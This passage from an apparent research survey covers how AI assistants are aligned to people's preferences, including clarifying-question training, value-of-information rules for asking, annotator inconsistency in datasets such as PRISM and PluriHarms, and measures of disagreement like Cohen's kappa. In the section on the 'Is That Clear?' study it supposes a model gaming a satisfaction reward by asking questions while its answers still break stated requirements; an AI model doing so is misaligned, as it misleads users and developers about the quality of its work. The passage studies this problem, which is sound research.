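Preferences also change. If Marek learns about the rent and changes his mind, a model can reasonably serve the better-informed preference. But if he cares less about money after five years of working behind the counter, neither his old preference nor his new one is simply better informed. If a model serves whatever he wants at the moment, changing his preferences might also be easier than satisfying the ones he has.

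Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that the target should be the norms of the system's role, which for a general-purpose model means the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what the person wants. If a choice is hard, it helps them make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It respects their values, even when these conflict with an immediate request, and considers other people. With Marek, it would probably say what is good about the plan, point out the missing rent, and leave the decision to him.

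That is more useful guidance than "maximise Marek's satisfaction". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, since annotators judge answers against standards such as helpfulness. But people can disagree about what a good assistant would do. Some would want it to refuse to polish Marek's plan for the bank until he adds the rent, while others would find that insufferable.

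### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which Gabriel co-authored, continues this argument. It proposes "thick" models of value, which have some built-in structure for what counts as a value and how values relate to each other. The name comes from philosophy, where a thick concept both describes and evaluates. For example, calling someone "brave" praises them and describes how they behave, whereas "better" only praises.

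One objection to relying on preferences is that they mix values with everything else that affects a choice, such as addiction, fashion and social pressure. Writing values down in ordinary language doesn't solve this, because the words can be interpreted in too many ways. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" could support giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the material without solving the questions.

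Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to add structure. A developer can restrict what counts as a value, for example by excluding things people want only as a means to something else, such as money. A developer can also require that a value come from real situations or practices, or that it hold up across many points of view. Finally, a developer can require that a new value improve on an old one in the judgment of the people who hold it, for instance by correcting an oversight.

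*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), by Klingefjord and colleagues, defines values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". In the study, a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to, say, a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to when choosing their words, such as whether the answer was kind or supportive. A preference survey would have collected rankings of advice for and against abortion, and an open comment box might have collected slogans.

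People on opposite sides of the abortion debate might well agree on those criteria. It is less clear how much their agreement would settle, since they could agree that the answer should be compassionate and still disagree about which answer is compassionate. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as mostly theoretical so far, with few working examples.

### Norms also come from somebody's judgements

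A preferentist can reply that appealing to the norms of a good assistant still relies on preferences. A model can't look up those norms, so people have to state them, and what they say depends on how they would like assistants to behave. The developer still has to collect those opinions and decide what to do when they conflict.

The critics concede much of this. Gabriel writes that, in practice, AI can align only with beliefs about value, not with value itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training assistants on human judgements of ideal assistance, and discuss at length whose judgements should count.

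Researchers still disagree about whether those judgements are the target or only evidence about it. If they are the target, an annotator who prefers the answer that flatters Marek can be wrong only by misreporting that preference. If they are evidence, a developer can ask the annotator for a reason, discard a hasty choice, or give more weight to people who know about small businesses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of annotators who mostly fail to notice a certain kind of discrimination, and would count this as an error in the data even if it were the majority view.

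Preferentists can try to get the same result by counting only informed preferences. Edelman and colleagues answer that deciding which preferences are informed already requires a view about what matters. That seems right, but the same objection applies to their own proposal, because somebody has to decide which values count as improvements. Both sides therefore need human judgements and some standard for correcting them. The critics are more open about the standard, though they haven't shown how to get people to agree on one.

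### Training a model to ask

When someone's intent is unclear, a model can ask a clarifying question. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) argues that ordinary preference training discourages this. Annotators usually compare single responses, and a complete answer based on a guess looks better to them than a question whose benefit they can't yet see.

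Zhang and colleagues therefore scored each question by the share of simulated users who ended up with the answer they wanted. Several simulated users share the same ambiguous request, but each has a different correct answer in mind. The model asks its question, each user replies, and the model then answers each of them.

Suppose four people ask when the football season starts, and three mean soccer while one means American football. A direct answer about soccer satisfies three of the four, so it scores 0.75. Asking which sport they mean scores 1 if it leads to the right answer for everyone. If all four had meant soccer, the direct answer would also have scored 1. Zhang and colleagues broke such ties in favour of answering directly, then trained the model on the resulting comparisons with DPO.

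The experiments tested the method on 1,960 factual questions with three small open models. On Llama 3, a model that always answered directly scored 24.8 out of 100 for matching the answers users wanted, and a model taught by example to ask questions scored 31.5. Further training with an ordinary reward model lowered the second score slightly to 30.9, while the new method, which trains on how the next turns went, raised it to 36.5. The new method also beat the ordinary reward model by more than four points on each of the other two models.

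The model that scored 36.5 asked a question every time. A version that chose when to ask did so for 57% of requests and scored 29.1, so it gained little more than a third as much over answering directly. The requests were also factual questions with a known answer for each interpretation, so nobody had to judge whether the final answer was good.

Wu and colleagues extended the idea to writing, coding and mathematics. Let h be the conversation so far, m the model's next response, f the simulated turns that follow, and g the user's goal. The reward for the response is the average value of the conversations it leads to:

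$$\text{reward}(m) = \mathbb{E}_f\big[R(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

$$R = \text{task success} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{length}, 1) + \text{interactivity}$$

The length term penalises conversations that take the user a long time to read and write, and λ sets the size of the penalty. An AI judge scores interactivity. For the function that splits text into words, a judge of immediate helpfulness rated the reply with code higher, although the code was wrong. The new reward was higher for the reply with questions, because the code later in that conversation worked.

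Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or their trained model, CollabLLM. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. The prompted model did worse than CollabLLM, and one participant complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". CollabLLM also asked too much. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on about 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but it failed to answer 28% of the clear ones directly, up from about 10%.

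CollabLLM was trained with a simulated user whose goal was fixed from the start, such as reproducing a particular article. It therefore learned to draw out an existing goal, which may be a different skill from helping Marek work out what he wants. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), multi-turn training consistently matches or beats single-turn training only when the simulated user is sufficiently human-like.

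Even a good clarifying question helps only if the model can use the answer. In experiments on financial questions, *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the models' main difficulty was answering correctly after the clarification, not deciding whether to ask. Edelman and colleagues object more fundamentally that asking "only defers the problem" if the model has no account of what a value is. If the model asks Marek whether he wants encouragement or criticism, he may well say encouragement, because he doesn't know about the rent. To ask him a useful question, the model must already have judged that the rent matters.

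### When a question costs more than a guess

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for when a model should ask the user for clarification. The model estimates how much the user's reply would improve its answer, and asks only if that improvement outweighs the user's effort in reading the question and replying. Otherwise, it acts immediately.

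In a simplified case, a model can either guess what the user wants or ask a question that always leads to the right answer. Suppose its guess is right with probability p, a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and asking subtracts c for the inconvenience to the user. Guessing is then worth p on average and asking is worth 1 − c, so the model should ask when c is less than 1 − p. If its guess has an 80% chance of being right, it should ask only when c is below 0.2.

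Now suppose the user can correct a wrong guess, and let k be the burden of doing so. Guessing is worth 1 − (1 − p)k, so the model should ask only when the burden of asking, c, is less than (1 − p)k. At 80% confidence, asking must be less than a fifth as burdensome as correcting. If Marek wants a shorter summary, he can say so afterwards more easily than he can answer a question about length first. But nobody can correct a condolence note after Dana has read it, so it makes sense to ask before writing one even when the model is fairly sure.

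Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the full rule on simulated household tasks, such as making breakfast for someone with unstated wishes like non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of those wishes, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions when set to think longer. The rule still depends on a language model's estimate of how well each answer would suit each possible intent, so it inherits any mistakes in that subjective score. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues haven't yet tested it with real users.

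Telling a model that the user's time is valuable changes what it asks. *LHAW* (2026) studies agents working on long tasks with missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 56% of the checkpoints when the prompt described the user as a busy executive and 64.9% when it described a supervisor, but it gained more from each question with the busy executive.

An assistant's questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before answering. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task, for example by scheduling an installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week away.

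People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They spent 55 seconds on average reviewing each answer, compared with 81 seconds in the other group, and accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39%. They were also more likely to accept a fault in a part of the answer that a question had covered (60%) than in a part no question had covered (43%).

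Some of the extra acceptance may have been reasonable, because the answers did follow the preferences they had just given. They also accepted more of the correct answers. But both groups saw the same number of faults, so the higher satisfaction did not mean the answers met more of the stated requirements. If a developer used satisfaction as the reward, a model could earn a higher reward by asking questions, even when its answers still broke those requirements.

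## Whether annotators have stable preferences

Most preference datasets record each annotator's answer to a question only once. If an annotator preferred the answer that flattered the user on Monday, the data doesn't show whether they would have preferred it again on Thursday. The Bradley–Terry model treats any such change as chance. But some people change their answers because they had no opinion to begin with, and others because they form one each time from whatever the question brings to mind. An annotator who gives the same answer every time can still have misunderstood what the developer was asking.

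### Non-attitudes, constructed preferences and readings of "helpful"

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the answers were so weakly related that many respondents seemed to be choosing at random. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this literature to RLHF, explain that people without an opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When a survey adds an "I don't know" option, the distribution of answers can change a lot. Similarly, an annotator may have no preference between two adequate greetings but still have to choose one.

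A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no complete ranking of their options and build one from the considerations that seem relevant at the time. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic reported that people would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. A stored ranking would have given the same order both times. Wording can also change what people choose, as when they hear of a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% mortality rate.

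Constructed preferences still carry some information. Someone judging a chatbot's neutral answer to a political question may think first of fairness or evasiveness, and may care about both.

Annotators can also interpret the same criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. An annotator who takes it to mean "encouraging" will consistently give top marks to the answer that flatters Marek. That preference is stable, but it reflects a different criterion from the one the developer had in mind.

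Each problem has its own test:

| Problem | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Repeat the question later | The answer changes although nothing else has |
| Constructed preference | Reword the question, keeping its meaning | The answer changes with the wording |
| Hurried or careless answering | Swap the order of the responses | The choice follows the position |
| Different readings of a criterion | Compare groups of annotators, or interview them | People who otherwise judge alike diverge on one item |

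Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest checking whether an annotator takes a coherent position across several questions about the same value. None of these tests is conclusive, because a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same answers.

### Asking the same people again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest of annotators who had compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer much better and 59% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better.

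The remaining 32% includes ties as well as reversals, because participants could also say that the answers were about the same. One would expect a difference between strong and slight preferences, but with so few comparisons this one could easily be chance.

Even a precise figure of 68% would leave open what the participants' answers meant. Leave ties aside, and suppose everyone picks their favourite with probability p each time. The chance of making the same choice twice is then

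$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. Now suppose instead that a share q of the answers are coin flips and the rest never change. The chance of the same choice twice is

$$(1-q) + \tfrac{q}{2}$$

which equals 0.68 when q is 0.64. So the same result fits a group in which everybody has a fairly reliable preference and a group in which nearly two thirds of the answers are non-attitudes.

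Annotators' consistency varies widely when they repeat other subjective tasks. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a single participant revisited their own chatbot conversation after some weeks and matched 60% of their earlier choices between responses. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked whether sentences in research papers were annoying, with some sentences secretly repeated. They gave the same label for 61 and 67 of the 80 repeats. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators who rescored 250 texts for subjectivity were less consistent, with correlations of only 0.58 and 0.42 between their first and second scores. Their second scores correlated more with each other (0.68) than with their own first scores, possibly because both had changed how they read the scale.

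When participants in *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) labeled the same online discussions again, most repeated their earlier label nearly every time, although one did so only 67% of the time. However, one label was far more common than the others, so a participant could look consistent just by always choosing it.

General views about AI seem steadier than judgements of particular answers. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, 92% agreed that their old statement still reflected their preferences, though 47% chose to edit it. Participants saw their old statements when they answered, so this was an easier test than asking them to write new ones.

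### Contradictions in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. In the first, PRISM (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024), 1,500 people chatted with language models and scored the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The second comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100.

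Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of within-person shifts.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's own rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |

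These rates probably overstate the problem. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, and more than half of its similar pairs contained one prompt that was worse than the other. For example, one prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and its partner asked about teenagers. According to the paper's later analysis, annotators gave the worse prompt a clearly higher score, as they should have, in about 106 of the 240 pairs counted as inconsistent. Excluding those pairs, the rate is about 20%.

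PRISM has a similar problem, because in 70 of its 136 inconsistent pairs the two responses were not identical. An appendix also reports that 55% of a much larger set of 43,933 PRISM pairs were inconsistent, close to the median annotator's rate in the table. PRISM participants rated up to four responses to the same opening prompt, so that set probably includes many pairs whose responses deserved different scores.

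The cleanest evidence is 44 cases in which an annotator rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. In the most striking case, a user wrote "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the same annotator scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, including the greeting and a correct answer about geocaching that one annotator scored 89 one time and 15 another. They classified 14 as constructed preferences, including one where a model declined to take a side on whether Kanye West is a good role model and the annotator scored the response 87 and 54. Four cases looked like mistakes, such as scores of 47 and 1 from the same annotator for a response that only repeated the user's message.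 The last was a real but unsettled view about whether a model should agree with a political statement.

The 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which topics people could have preferences about. They assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases involving generic exchanges as non-attitudes.

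The annotator who scored the greeting may also have had a reason. Kirk and colleagues report that PRISM participants saw the opening responses from several models side by side. The same greeting might deserve 100 beside three bad replies and much less beside three good ones. The score would then depend on the other responses, which is a problem for anyone who treats it as a property of the greeting, but it wouldn't mean that the annotator had no preference.

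PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that, in the researchers' judgement, made the same request in different words. Annotators' two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

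Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey with reworded questions, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) gave scores at least 15 points apart for equivalent content.

### What the 18.6% figure measures

Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To measure this, they repeatedly drew five PluriHarms annotators and took the majority verdict, with a rating of 50 as the cutoff. They compared verdicts from samples of all annotators with verdicts from samples of the more consistent half and the less consistent half.

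Using only the more consistent half of the annotators flipped the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), while using only the less consistent half flipped it for 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, so removing inconsistent annotators flips about one verdict in nine. Li and colleagues also deliberately filled PluriHarms with borderline prompts, where a small shift can change the majority, so a dataset with more clear-cut prompts would probably have fewer flips.

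"Inconsistent" has a different meaning in this analysis. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of their ratings within a theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of their ratings}}$$

where the random sets are the same size as the theme. A value of 1 means that an annotator's ratings within a theme vary as much as ratings picked at random. Most annotators scored below 1, so their ratings had some structure.

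Prompts on one theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are. An annotator who gives every prompt about self-harm an 80 will look more consistent than one who rates a question about keeping a friend safe differently from a request for methods, though the second annotator's ratings may be more thoughtful.

The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as more harmful than the other half did, by 13.2 points on average. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half that much. This is good evidence that the two groups differ systematically, but it doesn't show which group is closer to what people would think on reflection. A developer who keeps only the more consistent annotators gets a stricter model, which may or may not be more accurate.

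### Scores that contradict choices

The preferences annotators express can also depend on whether they score responses separately or compare them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had 13 crowdworkers score single responses from 1 to 7, while another 13 compared the same responses in pairs and could call them equal. For 59% of 500 pairs, the scores implied a different verdict from the comparisons.

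Most of these mismatches involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The two formats produced opposite winners for 14.2% of the pairs, about a third of those where both produced a winner. Different people used each format, so individuals were not contradicting themselves, unlike Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers. Crowdworkers who used the same format also disagreed often. Bansal and colleagues found only 62.7% agreement between one annotator's comparisons and the majority of three others, with half credit when one side called a tie.

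Some of the mismatch seems to come from the format, though. In one example, annotators who compared two responses preferred the dense one and found the other dull, but those who scored each response separately marked the dense one down heavily, partly for not following the instructions.

The evaluation format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a language model. They then measured how often people preferred the picks to a rival model's answers. When people compared answers, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When people scored answers, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively.

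Kirk and colleagues' participants talked to four models at once, then scored each conversation and ranked the models. The model with their highest score was also first in their ranking 68.8% of the time. That is far above the 25% expected by chance, but low for two answers the same person gave about the same conversations within minutes. Behaviour matched stated preferences even less often. The model people spoke to first, or wrote to most, was the one they said they preferred in only about 30% to 39% of cases.

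### Inattention, noise and averages

Inattention probably explains the 47 for a response that only repeated the user's message, and it could explain some of the larger swings on the slider. But Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items. Bansal and colleagues likewise found that the responses in contradictory pairs were closer in quality than those in consistent pairs, whereas someone who clicks without reading would contradict themselves about as often on easy pairs as on hard ones.

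Screening out inconsistent annotators would also be difficult. Ghafouri and colleagues found almost no relationship between annotators' inconsistency and their age, education, politics, psychological traits or other characteristics. Reliability varied continuously across annotators, with no split between a reliable group and an unreliable one.

Another reply is that better statistics can handle unreliable answers. A developer could, for example, give each annotator a in the Bradley–Terry model a reliability k:

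$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(k_a\,(r(x,A) - r(x,B))\big)$$

An annotator with k = 0 chooses at random, and training ignores their answers. Other versions add a term for each item, or let the reward model assign each response a range of scores. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but argue that different causes of inconsistency need different treatment. For example, developers should discard non-attitudes, but rewrite the question if annotators have misread a criterion.

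For constructed preferences, the statistical approach works better than that reply suggests. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that a developer can defensibly train on it. The approach works less well when all annotators share an influence. If a technical phrase makes everyone more nervous, the model can't attribute the effect to particular annotators, so it learns that the phrase is harmful.

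The same distinction determines whether errors average out. A rating can be split into three parts:

$$\text{rating} = \text{considered view} + \text{shared error} + \text{individual error}$$

Averaging the answers of n independent people divides the typical individual error by √n. If individual errors are typically 30 points, the average of 100 answers is typically off by about 3. But if the question's wording raises everyone's answer by 15 points, the average is still 15 points too high.

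Majority votes behave similarly. If all annotators would prefer the same response on reflection, and each has an 80% chance of choosing it, a majority vote of five picks it 94% of the time. If a misleading cue lowers each annotator's chance to 40%, a vote of five is right 32% of the time and a vote of 101 only about 2%, so adding annotators makes the wrong answer look better established.

Average preferences can be very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) measured people's preferences about advertising in chatbot responses and repeatedly split the data into random halves. The reliability of the overall preferences was about 0.97, which shows that individual errors largely cancelled out. This test can't detect a shared error, such as one caused by the interface everyone used, because people in both halves would have made it.

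Rewording a question is a better check of whether preferences are stable than repeating it. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) had new groups of 30 people rate 30 of its items again. Their average ratings correlated with the original averages at 0.98 when the wording stayed the same and at 0.97 when it changed slightly. But the raters were judging how likely something was, and people may answer such questions more consistently than questions about harm or tact.

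PluriHarms shows averaging both succeeding and apparently failing. These are the three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent:

| Request | Scores more than 30 points apart | Average, first wording | Average, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| How to reverse-engineer an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| How to override reactor safety controls | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

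More than a fifth of annotators changed their score sharply on the app prompts, but in both directions, so the averages differ by only about one point. A similar share did so on the reactor prompts, but there the averages differ by 15 points. If the two reactor requests are equivalent, a reward model trained on a hundred annotators' scores would have a substantial error. But someone who isn't an engineer could reasonably find "maximize reactor power output" less alarming than a request to ignore alarms, so part of the gap may be a fair response to the prompts' wording.

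Developers can remove some shared errors once they know about them. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people preferred the model shown last of four 28.6% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected by chance. Because the software placed the models at random, this bias didn't favour any model. The wording of a question is harder to randomise, because someone first has to write a second version that means the same thing.

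### What better questions would cost

The cheapest remedy is to repeat some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They also recommend placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, so that people don't just remember their answers. In their example, a developer who pays $5,000 for 10,000 annotations would pay $250 more for 500 repeats.

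*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) asked participants to judge what a household robot should do in various scenes, and had all of them answer the same 20 scenarios again. It gave more weight in the combined result to participants whose answers were steadier.

A developer could use the same weights when training a reward model, but this risks favoring annotators who are consistent for the wrong reasons. An annotator who always picks the longer response will pass every retest. Retests also can't show that an annotator interprets "helpful" as "encouraging".

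Testing for the influence of wording costs more. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that including reworded versions of 10% to 15% of items adds 15% to 25% to the usual budget. To find out whether groups of people understand a criterion differently, they recommend repeating 20% to 30% of items after a week or two, recruiting annotators from different populations, and interviewing 10 to 20 of them about how they made their choices. This adds at least 50% to the budget. It might be cheaper to replace the vague criterion with separate questions about whether a response is accurate, complete and clearly written.

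Developers can also let annotators say that they have no preference. This costs almost nothing to add, and people use it: in Bansal and colleagues' study, 31% of the human verdicts on pairs were "equal". But it leaves the developer with a decision, because the standard loss needs a winner and a loser. Bansal and colleagues dropped the ties before training. A developer could instead count a tie as half a vote for each response:

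$$\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

where d is the difference between the two scores. This loss is smallest when d is zero, so the reward model learns to score the responses equally. That is right if the annotator thinks they are equally good, but wrong if the annotator has no idea which is better, in which case the answer says nothing about d and the developer should leave it out. The form therefore needs separate options for "equally good" and "can't judge".

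Asking annotators how strong their preference is would also take little extra work. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and its retest gives some reason to trust strong preferences more. The paper therefore trained and tested its reward model only on strong preferences. Getting cleaner labels this way meant discarding more than half of the pairs in which the annotator had preferred one answer, leaving 291 of 673. It also removed the close calls, from which a reward model could learn that two answers are nearly equally good.

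Nobody has yet shown that this kind of filtering produces a better reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators or giving them less weight would help. A developer could test filtering by training two reward models on equal amounts of data, one filtered and one not, and comparing how well they predict choices that people repeat when asked again.

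## Why annotators disagree with one another

Two annotators may prefer different answers because one of them made a mistake, or because they read the request differently, like different kinds of writing, or hold different values. What a trainer should do depends on the cause. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines split votes in two preference datasets and includes examples of all four causes.

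| Source of the split | Example | What a trainer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Asked how to find a generator of a mathematical group, a response proposes the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers | Ask someone who knows the subject, then correct or drop the label |
| Ambiguous request | Told to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself as robust and scalable, while the other shows a command prompt and waits | Give annotators the missing context, or train the model to ask |
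| Taste | Asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response takes 356 words and the other 53 | Learn each user's taste, or pick a default that users can change |
| Conflicting values | Asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response rejects the idea and the other lists some | Choose a policy openly and take responsibility for it |

More votes help with errors, unless annotators all make the same one. For the question about pets, more votes would only show which side is more popular. The categories also overlap. An annotator who prefers the 53-word answer may dislike long answers in general, or may have imagined a user standing in a shop.

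### Agreement rates and chance

The contractors who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high. A separate group who had supplied no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. People don't fully agree with themselves either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a small retest in which annotators repeated their own choice 68% of the time.

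*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that its contractors agreed with each other 72% of the time. They agreed with the researchers at the same rate, and taking the majority vote of three contractors raised that to 77%. Independent mistakes would produce a gain of about that size. If everyone, including the researchers, picks the better summary 83% of the time, two people agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three agrees with a researcher 78% of the time. But the figures would be the same if nobody made mistakes and 83% of people preferred the same summary in each pair. The gain from voting therefore doesn't show that the minority was wrong.

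Raw agreement rates are also hard to compare, because people who answer at random still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

A_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree. A_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, if each kept their own mix of answers but assigned them to items at random. Kappa is 1 when they agree on every item and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

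Suppose two annotators mark 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable and give the same verdict on 82 of them.

| | Each accepts 50 answers | Each accepts 90 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 41 | 81 |
| Both reject | 41 | 1 |
| They differ | 18 | 18 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0 |

In the second case, the annotators agree so often only because both accept nearly everything. Each rejects ten answers, but they reject only one in common, as chance would predict.

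Kappa can also make good agreement look bad. When Lu and colleagues had two annotators judge whether a user's remembered preference was still valid, the two agreed in all 400 cases, yet kappa was undefined. This happens when both annotators give every case the same label, because chance agreement is then also 100% and the formula divides by zero. Raw agreement is therefore worth reporting alongside kappa. If InstructGPT's contractors chose each side half the time and never called a tie, their 72.6% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.45.

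### Split votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Most preference datasets have one label per pair or publish only the combined verdict, so they don't show who disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels for two datasets that had several annotators per pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators, who could call a tie or say whether their preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators scoring each response from 1 to 5. The team also restored the pairs with high disagreement that HelpSteer2's public release had left out.

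A pair of responses is diverging if annotators disagree about which is better and at least one of them has a significant preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it, so these disagreements went beyond mild preferences.

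The team then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have more than one cause, so each column adds up to about 160%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
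| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors and broken outputs | 14% | 24% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, with errors playing a smaller part. The table supports this, but it relies on the researchers' own reading of the responses. Three of them labeled 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed with a kappa of just under 0.6, so identifying the cause of a disagreement is itself somewhat subjective. Responses also differ in length on pairs where all annotators agree, so estimating how many disagreements length causes would require comparing the 38% and 44% with the rates for agreed pairs.

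### Missing context and different tastes

If annotators disagree because a request is ambiguous, telling them more about the user should make them agree more. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contextualized Evaluations* with requests such as "Is coffee good for you?" They used language models to write follow-up questions and plausible answers (for example, that the user has hypertension), and showed these to some of the evaluators.

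With this context, people agreed about 3 to 5 percentage points more often and AI judges about 3 to 10 points more often. In some cases, the context also reversed which of two language models ranked higher. The gain for people is modest. If agreement starts near 70%, as it did for InstructGPT, five more points would still leave people disagreeing about a quarter of the time. Some of the gain may have come from the procedure, because evaluators who saw the context checked each response against every stated wish before judging it. A shared checklist can make judgements more alike even without new information.

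Differences in taste can be larger. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had people compare writing by models that reason before answering with writing by models that don't. Pairs of annotators agreed barely more often than the 50% expected by chance, and Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that handles more than two annotators, was only 0.07. Individual annotators still had clear preferences. One favoured the reasoning models 70% to 80% of the time on most criteria, while another preferred them overall only 36.7% of the time.

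The study attributes the disagreement to annotators giving different weights to criteria such as engagement. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from comparing each annotator's judgments on individual criteria with their overall judgment, and someone who already prefers a text may favor it on the individual criteria too. In either case, a majority vote would mostly reflect which annotators the developer happened to hire.

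### Differences between countries and within them

PRISM, whose participants were born in 75 countries, shows regional differences in which models people like. Compared with the overall ranking of 21 models, PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports that samples of 100 people give very noisy rankings.

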